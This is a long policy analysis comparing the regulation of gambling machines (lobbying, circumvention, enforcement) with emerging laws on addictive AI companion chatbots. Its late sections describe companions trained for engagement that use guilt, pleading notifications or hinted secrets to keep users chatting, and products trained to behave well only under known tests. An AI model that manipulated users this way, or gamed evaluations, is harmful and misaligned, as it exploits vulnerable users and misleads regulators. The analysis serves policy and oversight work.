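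The rebels attached their amendments to the Finance Bill, which puts the Budget into law and which no government can risk losing. Theresa May led a minority government and was trying to win support for a Brexit deal that same week, so she had good reason to avoid a second fight with her own MPs, regardless of her views on roulette machines.

### The deal between Wilkie and Gillard

Australia came close to a much more ambitious reform because of a tied election. In August 2010 neither main party won a majority in the federal parliament, and Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, needed the votes of independent MPs. One of them, Andrew Wilkie from Tasmania, agreed to support the government if it introduced mandatory precommitment on every gambling machine in the country by 2014.

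Clubs and hotels responded with a national campaign with a reported budget of $20 million. They called the idea un-Australian and said it would force people to get a "licence to punt". They also campaigned against Labor MPs in marginal seats, many of them in New South Wales and Queensland, where clubs with gambling machines are part of social life. Clubs can put their case to voters on their own premises, which few other industries can do.

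The clubs had some good arguments. Many are non-profit associations that use machine income to pay for sports grounds, cheap meals and local jobs. They also warned that a card would deter casual players while people with serious problems found a way around it, which seems to be roughly what happened in Nova Scotia. But the clubs' dependence on machine income was also a concern, because much of the money came from people who were losing more than they could afford.

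Wilkie's influence lasted only as long as the government needed his vote. In November 2011 an opposition MP became Speaker of the House, which improved Labor's position by one vote. Two months later Gillard abandoned the 2014 deadline and proposed a trial in the Australian Capital Territory instead. Wilkie withdrew his support, and the trial never took place. In late 2012 parliament passed a weaker law that would have required machines to offer voluntary precommitment over the following years. A new government repealed those provisions in 2014, before they had any real effect.

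The campaign probably contributed to this outcome, but it is hard to say how much. Labor was already far behind in the polls, state governments disliked federal interference, and the new Speaker had made Wilkie's vote less important. Gillard said the plan did not have enough support in parliament, and the campaign may have been the main reason it lacked that support.

### Retreats in three states

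The same dispute then moved to the states, which license the machines. The New South Wales Crime Commission recommended mandatory cashless cards in 2022 to stop criminals from laundering money through the machines. Dominic Perrottet, the conservative premier, promised to introduce them by 2028. The Labor opposition offered only a trial and won the election in March 2023. Perrottet's coalition had been in power for 12 years, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the card.

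The new government banned political donations from clubs with gambling machines and sharply reduced the amount of cash that new machines could hold. But its trial let it postpone the decision until well after the election, and it has kept accounts voluntary against its own panel's advice.

Before Tasmania's 2018 state election, Labor promised to remove gambling machines from pubs and clubs. It lost to the Liberals after the hospitality industry campaigned hard against the plan, and later dropped the policy. In 2022 the Liberal government announced a loss-limit card, but shelved it two years later under pressure from the same industry.

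Victoria made the card compulsory in its 2025 trial but left the limits optional. Whether the government had weakened the plan is disputed. A July press release said that customers would have to set loss limits. According to Parliament of Victoria's *Poker machines* (2025), the gaming minister, Enver Erdogan, later called this an error that officials had quickly corrected. When asked which stakeholders had requested the change, Erdogan rejected the premise of the question. He also pointed to other rules, such as slower spins and compulsory closing between 4 and 10 a.m.

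Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Alliance pulls support for Vic pokies trial* (2025) makes the more serious complaint that the government had dropped its timetable. An earlier minister had announced dates for the trials and the statewide introduction, but after a cabinet reshuffle Erdogan would not commit to any. The government had also not published a plan for evaluating the trial. Without an evaluation plan and a date for statewide introduction, a government can keep finding reasons to run more trials.

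### Why governments that tax machines hesitate

A government that limits gambling loses tax revenue at once, while most of the benefits arrive later and go to other people. The Alliance cites a Victorian government report that estimated the social cost of gambling at $14.1 billion in 2023. The state collected about $2.3 billion in gambling tax that year. The social cost is far larger, but it falls on families, employers and health services, and only part of it ever appears in the state's budget, while the tax revenue appears there every year.

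A reform that works also costs a government more than one that fails. If problem gamblers supply 40% of machine revenue and a loss limit halves their losses, revenue falls by a fifth, and so does any tax set as a fixed share of it. A voluntary card that hardly anyone uses costs the treasury almost nothing beyond the equipment. A finance minister therefore has a reason to prefer the card even without any lobbying.

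This may help explain why Australia's boldest plan came from the federal government, since the states collect the machine taxes. In Britain the Treasury openly made revenue a condition of the reform. According to Hansard, the government argued that reducing harm from FOBTs should not mean having fewer doctors and teachers. That is a legitimate concern, and the government addressed it by finding the money elsewhere.

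### What the successful reforms had in common

Three of the stricter measures in force today are Norway's removal of slot machines, Britain's £2 limit and the mandatory limits at the Crown Melbourne casino. The Norwegian and British governments replaced some of the lost income. Norwegian charities received a share of the state company's surplus, and the British Treasury received revenue from a higher tax on online casinos.

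Each reform also left part of the gambling business unharmed or better off. Norway's state-owned company took over the machine market, and British arcades and casinos lost a competitor. The Crown Melbourne rules applied only to that casino, which a royal commission had just found unfit to hold its licence, and changed nothing for the state's pubs and clubs. By contrast, Wilkie's plan united Australia's clubs and hotels against it.

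The governments also set a date by which the whole industry or venue had to comply, and did not make the reform depend on a trial. The court case delayed Norway's date by 18 months, but the law stayed in place. In Britain, people outside the government could punish further delay. Wilkie had similar power in 2010, but his deadline was more than three years away, and he lost that power well before it arrived.

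Three cases are too few to support a theory, and reasons for success are always easy to find afterwards. New South Wales had a recommendation from its Crime Commission, a committed premier and a proposed date, but it still has no mandatory card. The pattern is most useful as a warning that a reform with a distant deadline and no replacement for lost revenue is likely to get weaker.

### AI companies' money in American elections

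AI companies have begun to spend heavily on US elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, started with around $100 million. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

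Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The AI industry is therefore divided, much as the British gambling industry was over FOBTs. But the two networks mainly disagree about how to regulate AI in general, so their spending is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots or feeds.

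Sledge describes the cryptocurrency industry's approach in 2024, which was to build up a huge fund, spend it against a few prominent critics and support friendly candidates in both parties. The AI networks tried something similar in New York. They spent over $21 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary who had co-written the state's safety law for advanced AI models. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

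Spending did not reliably win elections for either side. The competitive general election race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the South Carolina Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican candidate, who lost. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry's political spending was clearly not working.

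Election results may understate its influence, however. A state legislator who watched millions of dollars go into one primary might decide not to propose a chatbot bill, and nobody would count that as a victory for the industry. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one aim of the spending. The money has also reached state elections, where campaigns are cheaper. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports spending there by both sides. In 2025, Meta, which makes both feeds and AI characters, set up its own super PACs for state races.

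### Weakened bills and federal preemption

Before passing California's law on companion chatbots, legislators amended the bill to remove the provision that most resembled gambling regulation. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, or otherwise encouraging them to use the product more. Some children's groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support because they thought the final version was too weak.

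These groups preferred a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology trade groups lobbied against it. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker bill and vetoed the stricter one on the same day. He said the stricter bill was so broad that it might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. The concern is plausible, because a company can hardly prove that a chatbot will never say something harmful. The same argument does not apply to unpredictable rewards, which a company can leave out.

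Companies have also acted voluntarily. In late 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI's change went further than most laws required. But both companies acted after bereaved parents had sued them, and a company can reverse a voluntary policy at any time.

The industry's larger aim is federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from making or enforcing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told advisers to draft national legislation to override them. Under the order, this legislation should leave state child safety laws in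 place, which may push states towards protecting children and away from limiting products for adults.

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the United States in its competition with China. The burden on small companies is a stronger argument for chatbots than it was for gambling machines, because a slot machine stays in one venue and has to meet one state's standard, while a chatbot company serves every state at once and may not know where a user is. But a single national standard would solve this problem only if Congress wrote one, and the ten-year ban that the House passed contained no rules for companion chatbots.

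## Circumvention and enforcement

A limit that survives lobbying can still fail after it becomes law. A supplier can redesign its product so that the rule no longer covers it, or break the rule and hope that nobody enforces it. Players can also move to a supplier outside the regulator's control. Regulators have had quick successes against redesigned products, but much less where the supplier had no licence they could threaten to revoke.

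### Redesigning the product

British bookmakers tried new roulette-like games in the week that the £2 limit on FOBTs began. The BBC's *Bookmakers pull new games after Gambling Commission warning* describes Betfred's game, in which two cyclists raced around a velodrome on a screen in the shop. The track was numbered from 1 to 36, and the winning number was where the rear cyclist caught the one in front. As in roulette, customers could also bet on odd or even numbers, colours, rows and columns. They could bet up to £500, 250 times the new FOBT limit. Paddy Power's Pick 'n' 36 used the same range of numbers and took bets of up to £100, the old FOBT maximum.

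Customers placed these bets over the counter, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers threatened with action after new games 'undermine' FOBT stake cut*. Betfred argued that its product was therefore not a machine game, and that staff could talk to customers as they handed in their betting slips. Its argument had some merit, because the £2 limit applied to machines, and the government had hoped for this kind of contact with staff when it introduced the £50 threshold in 2015.

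The Gambling Commission acted without waiting to settle that argument. Its chief executive had written to bookmakers the weekend before the limit took effect, warning them not to circumvent it. Both games were gone by the end of Tuesday, the limit's second day. The Commission also warned a third bookmaker, which Racing Post understood to be William Hill, before it could launch a similar product. *Following a warning from the regulator two major high street bookmakers have removed products* (Gambling Commission, 2019) said the Commission might investigate the senior staff responsible, as well as any other product outside the "spirit and intention of the new rules".

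The warning probably worked because a bookmaker cannot trade without a licence, and one new game is not worth risking the licence for. But no court decided whether the games were illegal. A regulator that can remove a possibly lawful product with a warning has a lot of discretion, and companies cannot easily know in advance what the spirit of a rule forbids.

A wider definition in the law would reduce the need for such warnings. Britain tried this when it limited stakes on online slots. According to Harris Hagan, the government wanted its definition to include hybrids such as slingo, which combines slots with bingo. In the consultation, 65% of respondents agreed with the proposed description and 22% did not. Some respondents thought it was so vague that companies could build games that worked like slots but were exempt. Companies had less reason to evade this limit than the one on FOBTs,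 because only 0.6% of online slots spins were above £5.

German manufacturers found a more durable workaround. German law limited the stake, prize and speed of each game, but these limits applied only to money, so manufacturers built machines that converted money into points. Suppose the limit is 20 cents every five seconds. A machine can stay within it by taking 20 cents at a time for 50 seconds, then let the player stake the resulting €2 worth of points on one spin, a bet ten times the limit.

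The economics ministry drafted an ordinance to restrict these games (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, *Sechste Verordnung zur Änderung der Spielverordnung*, 2013). The revised rules allow stakes only in euros or cents, and Landgraf (2020) quotes the upper house of parliament as wanting to rule out play with substitutes for money. Official testers also had to check each new type of machine against the "ban on money equivalents" in *Technical Guideline for gaming machines, Version 5.0*.

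The change seems to have achieved little. Gerhard Meyer, a gambling researcher at the University of Bremen, concludes that machines approved under the new rules have essentially the same features as the old points games. If he is right, machines with these features passed a test designed to exclude them. Bewersdorff (2020) disputes some of the criticism, noting that newspapers had reported that a player lost several thousand euros within ten days of the new standard taking effect, when the losses had taken 14 weeks. This correction does not address Meyer's point about how the machines work.

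Revenue figures do not show whether the German reform worked. Landgraf (2025) reports that players' losses on German machines were slightly higher in 2022 than in 2014, even though there were over 60,000 fewer machines. The reform may have failed, but prices had also risen, and the remaining machines may have been used more.

A supplier can also weaken a loss limit by how it counts losses. Norsk Rikstoto, Norway's monopoly for betting on horses, lets customers add their winnings from the past 365 days to their loss limits. Someone with a limit of NOK 5,000 who has won NOK 20,000 could lose NOK 25,000. The regulator, Lotteritilsynet, reports in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) that 97% of the company's high-risk customers had turned this option on. It accepts that these customers are not adding new money, but warns that the option lets them keep betting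 very heavily for a long time.

### Ignoring the rule

Companies kept selling paid loot boxes, random rewards that people buy in video games, after Belgium banned them. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission took the view that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law, and threatened sellers with prosecution. The decision amounted to a ban because no company could get a licence for them, as the researcher Leon Xiao explains in Queen Mary University of London's *Study claims country-wide loot box ban isn’t practically achievable*.

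In *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*, Xiao (2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium's App Store and found that 82 still sold loot boxes for real money. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports, reviewers had approved his plan before any of the data existed, so he could not have adjusted his method to get a striking result. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings in August 2022.

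The study counted games and did not measure how much Belgians spent, so spending on loot boxes could have fallen anyway. MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* lists Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix among the large companies that stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium. But a ban that only well-known companies follow may send their customers to less scrupulous ones.

The Belgian regulator had threatened to prosecute, but it had no licences to withdraw and faced a very large number of games from around the world. It might have done better to focus on the app stores, which control what an iPhone user in Belgium can easily install. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that a Belgian court referred a case against Apple's distribution company to the EU's highest court in 2025, but that the parties soon settled. It also reports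 that companies were still advertising games with illegal loot boxes to Belgians that year.

Licensed companies also break rules, but a regulator can do more about it. In October 2025 the company behind Betfred's website agreed to pay a penalty for some of its online slots, according to the Gambling Commission's *£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited* (2025). Some games celebrated losses as wins and some did not show players their net position, although the design rules had prohibited both since 2021. The company quickly withdrew the games.

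A £240,000 penalty probably would not deter a large company. In early 2026, British players were losing about that much every 40 minutes on online slots at the companies in the Commission's sample. The Commission did not say how much Betfred had earned from the games, so the penalty may have been larger or smaller than the profit. Betfred had already paid £2.87 million in 2022 for failures in customer protection and money-laundering controls, and that penalty did not prevent the later breach.

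Some breaches are more like negligence than defiance. For four months in 2024, a fault in Norsk Tipping's app prevented people with iPhones and iPads from excluding themselves from gambling. Lotteritilsynet fined the company NOK 36 million (roughly €3 million). It also fined Norsk Rikstoto NOK 6 million because a technical fault had let 806 customers bet beyond their loss limits over nearly three years. In both cases the regulator blamed inadequate testing.

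Inspections can lead a company to improve its product without a fine. After the regulator criticized Norsk Tipping's tools for taking a break or self-excluding, the company made them easier to find. Self-exclusions from all its games then tripled, and those from its online casino rose by 350%. These figures cover only the first few months, and part of the increase was an initial peak. Still, many people who wanted to stop seem to have used the tools because they were easier to find.

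### Going to an unlicensed supplier

Gambling companies often warn that strict limits will push players towards illegal suppliers. The danger is real, though the companies have an interest in raising it. *Illegales Automatenspiel* (Bewersdorff, 2025) quotes an official German decree on illegal machines in bars, betting shops and back rooms. These machines accept banknotes of up to €500 and take stakes of €200 to €500 on a single spin. The *20-Punkte-Plan*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, puts the black market at nearly 30% and attributes its growth to the 2014 reform. The paper argues for changing the rules, so its estimates need independent support.

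Norway has tried harder than most countries to cut off illegal suppliers. It bans banks and payment companies from transferring money to or from unlicensed gambling companies, and has enforced this ban more strictly since about 2019. It also restricted foreign companies' television advertising. Since 2025 the regulator has ordered internet providers to block illegal gambling sites. The regulator has checked 661 sites and blocked 238, and another 72 complied after a letter or warning.

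According to two University of Bergen surveys, the estimated number of problem gamblers in Norway fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in 2022. Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022*, found that problem gamblers had fallen from 1.4% to 0.6% of the population and moderate-risk gamblers from 3.1% to 2.3%. An official at the regulator said there was "no doubt" that work against illegal companies had an effect (Vixio, *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*, 2023).

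The official's explanation is plausible. Fewer people played poker, casino games or sports bets on foreign websites in 2022 than in 2019. Pallesen, Syvertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Endring av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2019-2022*, followed the same people over those years. About 15% of those who had used only foreign sites for online casino games or sports betting still did so three years later, while about 57% of those who had used only Norsk Tipping still did. Spending on foreign sites also fell, from €600 million to €200 million a year, according to an industry analyst's estimate in *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, a page from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health.

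But a move away from foreign sites doesn't necessarily mean less problem gambling, and several other things changed at the same time. Norsk Tipping cut its monthly loss limit for online casino games from NOK 10,000 to NOK 7,500 in December 2020, and then to NOK 5,000 in September 2021. A national register of unsecured debts opened in mid-2019, which made it harder to take out loan after loan to gamble. People saw less gambling advertising of every kind, and the pandemic may have changed some habits permanently. The loss limits are at least as good an explanation as payment blocking, because so many Norwegian casino players used Norsk Tipping.

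The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the 2019 figure was unusually high. Hoffmann (2020), in *Norge har et spilleproblem*, noted that the combined number of problem and moderate-risk gamblers had risen by more than 50,000 since the previous survey. By 2022 the level was roughly back to that of 2013, so part of the fall may reflect a bad year or an inaccurate estimate in 2019.

Lower response rates may also explain part of the fall. Each survey invited 30,000 people, but valid answers fell from 9,248 in 2019 to 7,386 in 2022. The follow-up study found that people with gambling problems were less likely than others to answer a second time. If their response rate also fell more than other people's between the two surveys, the estimate would have fallen even with no real change. This probably cannot explain the whole fall, because problem gamblers would have had to become less than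 half as likely to answer, relative to everyone else, as they were in 2019.

The follow-up study itself found no significant change in problem gambling. Pallesen and colleagues suggest that this is because so many people with problems had dropped out, which left little room for improvement. Data from support services don't show a fall either. Calls to the national helpline were fairly stable, and contacts with another support organization rose sharply, although that organization may just have become better known. *De samfunnsøkonomiske besparelsene ved den norske reguleringen av pengespill* (2024) reports that the share of problem gamblers among Norsk Tipping's customers was rising. The national total could still have been falling if people with problems were moving to Norsk Tipping from foreign sites.

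Problem gambling in Norway probably fell, but perhaps by less than half. Payment blocking and advertising limits did much to move players to the legal company. The evidence that they reduced harm is much weaker.

### Offshore gambling since 2022

More recent figures from Lotteritilsynet point in different directions.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults using foreign gambling sites, quarterly survey | 3.8% | 2.6% |
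| People aged 15 and over using them, half-yearly survey | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Estimated losses on foreign sites | about NOK 1.4 billion | about NOK 1.9 billion |
| First-time helpline calls about gambling | 391 | 562 |
| Calls mainly or only about online casino games | 281 | 422 |

Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling* reports that losses rose by NOK 500 million, but the increase may not be real because the regulator changed how it estimated losses. Its 2025 estimate relied partly on website traffic, which includes teenagers betting with "skins", decorative items from video games. The quarterly survey showed a statistically significant fall in participation, but the half-yearly survey did not detect it.

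Another uncertain success is the drop in play on foreign casino sites. Among people who played online casino games, the share who had last played on a foreign site fell from 44% in 2022 to 18% in 2023. But the survey also switched from telephone interviews to a web panel that year, which could account for much of the fall. The share was 10% in both 2024 and 2025.

The few people who still use foreign sites seem to lose a lot of money. Dividing the estimated losses by the number of players in each survey gives about NOK 10,000 to NOK 17,000 per person in 2025. Norsk Tipping's online customers lost about NOK 2,800 each on the games that compete with foreign sites. The estimates are too crude for a precise ratio, but they suggest that the number of users greatly understates the importance of offshore gambling.

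Of the 422 helpline calls mainly or only about online casino games, 273 mentioned only foreign companies, 15 mentioned only Norsk Tipping and 110 mentioned both. The regulator's director worries that people who reach Norsk Tipping's loss limits may continue on illegal sites. The 110 calls that mentioned both are consistent with that, but they don't show which the callers used first. Norsk Tipping's online casino has doubled its customers in five years, to 400,000, so drawing people away from illegal sites may also be creating new casino players.

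### How AI products could escape a limit

There is little direct evidence yet about how AI companies would evade limits on engagement. Redesign is probably the most serious risk, because an AI companion trained to increase engagement might develop a replacement for a banned feature during training, without anyone planning it. When a government bans a feature of slot machines, a designer has to think of the replacement.

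If a law banned messages that make users feel guilty about leaving, a company could remove those messages and keep rewarding replies that prolong conversations. Training would then favour other tactics that worked, such as hinting at a secret or ending every reply with a question. A ban on a companion's needy pleas alone would still allow the four tactics that worked better than such pleas in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

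But training will not always produce a new way to hook users, and one of Meta's updates to its AI characters reduced the depth of engagement. To find one, a company would also have to keep training for engagement after the ban, and a law could restrict that training directly.

A rule could instead limit the result. A regulator could compare how long people stay after saying goodbye with how long they stay after a neutral farewell. That would cover tactics nobody had thought to list, much as Britain's definition of slots covers hybrids. But the German machines show that a product can pass a test and still defeat its purpose. A companion could say goodbye politely and send a pleading notification an hour later, so the test would have to cover notifications and return visits too.

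Foreign companion apps would be harder to exclude than foreign casinos. An online casino has to take customers' money, so a government can act through banks. A companion app can be free, or earn money from advertisers in another country. App stores are a better point of control, though results have varied. Foreign gambling apps are not available in Norway, according to Lotteritilsynet. Belgium's App Store, however, was full of games with illegal loot boxes. People can also use a companion through a website, and get around a blocked address with a virtual private network.

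It is hard to predict how many users would move. Someone who wants to play slots can use almost any casino, but someone attached to a particular companion may not want a substitute. That attachment could keep people using a legal product after it became less engaging, but it could also lead them to follow the same character to a foreign site if the legal version disappeared or changed too much.

Models that people download and run at home are the hardest to control. Once someone has a copy, there may be no company to fine, no payment to block and no record of use for a regulator to inspect. Gambling has no real equivalent, because it needs someone on the other side of the bet, and a slot machine simulator at home cannot pay out or take real money.

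But a model run at home lacks the commercial pressure that makes companion apps worrying. No company is testing which replies keep its owner most engaged, or earning more when the owner talks to it for another hour. The model may keep habits from its original training, and some owners will deliberately make it more absorbing. Setting one up takes some effort, so most people will probably keep using apps as long as the legal ones remain appealing. The Norwegian figures suggest that those who go elsewhere could include many of the heaviest users.

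### Which enforcement powers carry over

| Power | Use in gambling | Counterpart for AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The regulator can threaten a company's whole business | Little at present; app stores can remove apps |
| Testing before release | Laboratories check each game against a standard | Partial, because replies vary and models change |
| Payment blocking | Banks refuse transfers to illegal suppliers | Works for subscriptions and purchases, but not free apps |
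| Access to data | Regulators receive figures on sessions, stakes and losses | Possible for companies, but not for models run at home |

The lack of licensing is the biggest gap in enforcing limits on AI. Betfred and Paddy Power gave way within days because they needed the Gambling Commission's permission to operate, but democracies generally do not require a licence to offer a chatbot. A regulator that cannot withdraw a licence has to rely on fines and lawsuits, which take longer and are hard to enforce against a small company abroad.

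Testing carries over better to AI, although a laboratory would have to repeat the tests after major updates. It would also have to keep some of its scripted conversations secret, or companies could train their products to behave well only in the test.

Access to data could be more useful for regulating AI than it has been for regulating gambling. A regulator could require companies to report the usage figures they already record, in aggregate and separately for the heaviest users. The regulator could then see whether total use fell after a ban on one feature or whether people kept using the product for another reason.

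## Democratic rules for addictive AI products and their legal limits

Most of the tools governments have used on gambling machines now have a counterpart in a law or bill about chatbots or feeds. The table lists the main ones. Two are still proposals, which legislators could change a good deal before voting.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Nearest gambling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
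| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A reminder every three hours that the companion is not human | Player information |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A break reminder every three hours for known minors | Player information |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Companion rules start in January 2027 | No manipulative techniques to prolong minors' chats | Design rule |
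| Addictive Design Act (US) | Introduced in July 2026 | No "addictive design features" in chatbots for minors | Design rule |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | In force | Large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their design | Design rule |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Proposed in November 2026 | An off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Voluntary precommitment |
| Virginia's social media law | Enacted in 2025, challenged in court | One hour a day per app for under-16s unless a parent changes it | Time limit |
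| Australia's minimum age | In force since December 2025 | No social media accounts for under-16s | Age limit |

There appears to be no published evidence that any of these rules has reduced compulsive use or harm. Some are not yet in force, and most of the others don't require companies to report the data that would show an effect.

### Reminders and breaks

New York's law covers users of all ages. A companion app must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both when a conversation starts and at least every three hours while it continues. It must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

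California's law has stronger protections for minors but relies more on private lawsuits. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state. For users it knows are minors, the operator must provide the break reminder, disclose that the companion is AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Nobody inspects the product before release. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

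The word "knows" weakens these protections because the law does not require operators to find out anyone's age, so a company can limit its duties by not asking. The annual reports that begin in July 2027 will do little to show whether the reminders work. They must cover referrals to crisis services and the operator's suicide protocols, but not how long people use the product or whether anyone stops after a reminder.

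The gambling evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect from a three-hour reminder, since fewer than 2% of online gamblers stopped after even the improved version of a pop-up message. The reminder would also rarely have appeared in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day. It would reach some people who use companions for whole evenings, and they may need it most. A federal bill, H.R. 6489, has the same three-hour threshold, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

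### Connecticut's ban on manipulative techniques

Connecticut enacted a much more specific law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, on 27 May 2026. It applies to anyone who provides or operates an AI companion for personal use in the state. If operators know or have reason to believe that a user is under 18, they must have measures to stop the companion from using manipulative techniques intended to prolong the interaction. The act lists eight kinds, including excessive praise, mimicking a romantic relationship, and saying that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going.

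One clause bans simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor indicates that they want to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account. This closely matches the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The ban clearly covers the least effective of the five tactics, a plea not to leave a companion that needs the user, but it may not cover the most effective, a promise of "one more thing" to say. Another clause bans statements designed to discourage a break, and a court could well decide that this includes the promise.

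The words "intended" and "designed" could make the bans harder to enforce. A company that trains a companion on engagement may never have decided to make users feel guilty, and could argue that the technique emerged from training without anyone intending it. A separate clause against optimizing engagement in a way that disregards the other bans may close part of this gap, because people choose what to optimize.

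The operator's measures must "meet or exceed industry standards", but the act does not name a standard or require a laboratory test. If most companies do little, the industry standard may be low. Operators must also give minors and parents tools to manage screen time. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Breaking them violates the state's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. A British slots company must pass a laboratory test before it releases a game, while an AI companion company in Connecticut mainly risks an investigation afterwards.

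The enacted text does not contain the rule most like gambling regulation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) quotes wording, apparently from an earlier version, that banned rewards on a "variable ratio or variable interval" schedule, meaning that they arrive unpredictably. California had dropped a similar provision. Colorado kept one in HB 1263, which prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

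ITIF, a technology think tank, would prefer to require parental controls, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. This is a good argument for letting parents decide about avatars or memory. It is weaker for random rewards, since an educational chatbot could celebrate a good test result without making its rewards unpredictable. Parental controls also work only if parents use them, and few gamblers used the voluntary tools venues offered.

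### The two-hour conversation

The proposed federal Addictive Design Act goes further than Connecticut's law. U.S. House of Representatives' *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit companies from offering under-18s a chatbot with any "addictive design feature". The term means an element designed to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship with the user or keep the user on the chatbot. The bill gives six examples:

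- typing bubbles
- avatars
- storing and using personal information from earlier conversations
- requiring more engagement or payment to continue
- maintaining a conversation for longer than two hours
- impersonating a real person

The Attorney General could impose a penalty of $5,000 per violation and ask a court to order changes. A related series of events would count as one violation, so the total could be small for a large company. The sponsor's summary, *Addictive Design Act Section by Section* from Rep. Balint's office, describes a far more serious penalty of up to $5,000 for each young person affected, but a court would go by the bill's text.

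The two-hour rule is harder to check than it looks because the bill does not define a conversation. If a user can open a new chat after 1 hour and 59 minutes, the company complies even though the user keeps chatting. British online slots had a similar problem, because average session length changed when companies changed how they defined a session. Total daily time per account would be a better measure.

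There is also little evidence for some of the other items. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth affected attachment but memory mostly did not. Warmth is not on the list, although the general definition might cover it. The bill would authorize $3 million for research on the risks of chatbots for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, yet its findings already state that restricting these features is the "only effective means" of protecting young people. Its research provisions may be more useful than its bans, because companies would have to give funded researchers de-identified data or face penalties of up to $10 million.

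### Europe's approach to addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' health. Its clearest success against addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission published no figures on whether people watched less after the programme ended.

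The wider case against TikTok's feed is harder. In preliminary findings in February 2026, the Commission said that TikTok had not adequately assessed and reduced the risks of features such as infinite scroll (Verfassungsblog, 2026). A company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The DSA requires a process of risk assessment, while a British design standard requires a particular result, such as a spin that lasts 2.5 seconds. The European approach can cover features that nobody has thought of yet, but companies and regulators can argue for years about whether an assessment was good enough.

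The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and member states have yet to take positions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says that the proposal and the KIDS Act are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation. Any trader that targets EU consumers would have to let them turn off features that it designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). According to press reports on the draft, these features would include autoplay, rewards for daily streaks, and AI that simulates a relationship to keep people interacting (summarized in 张, 2026, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*).

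The parts about games are closer to gambling law. Paid loot boxes would have to show their odds, companies could not sell them to under-18s, and adults could disable them. Games would have to show the real-money value of items priced in in-game currencies. The companion apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues also used in-app currencies, so some of these rules could matter to them too.

Enforcement would be stronger than under the American laws. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. A separate article prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness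 Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). That would give regulators a legal basis for warnings like the one Britain's Gambling Commission sent about the cycling game.

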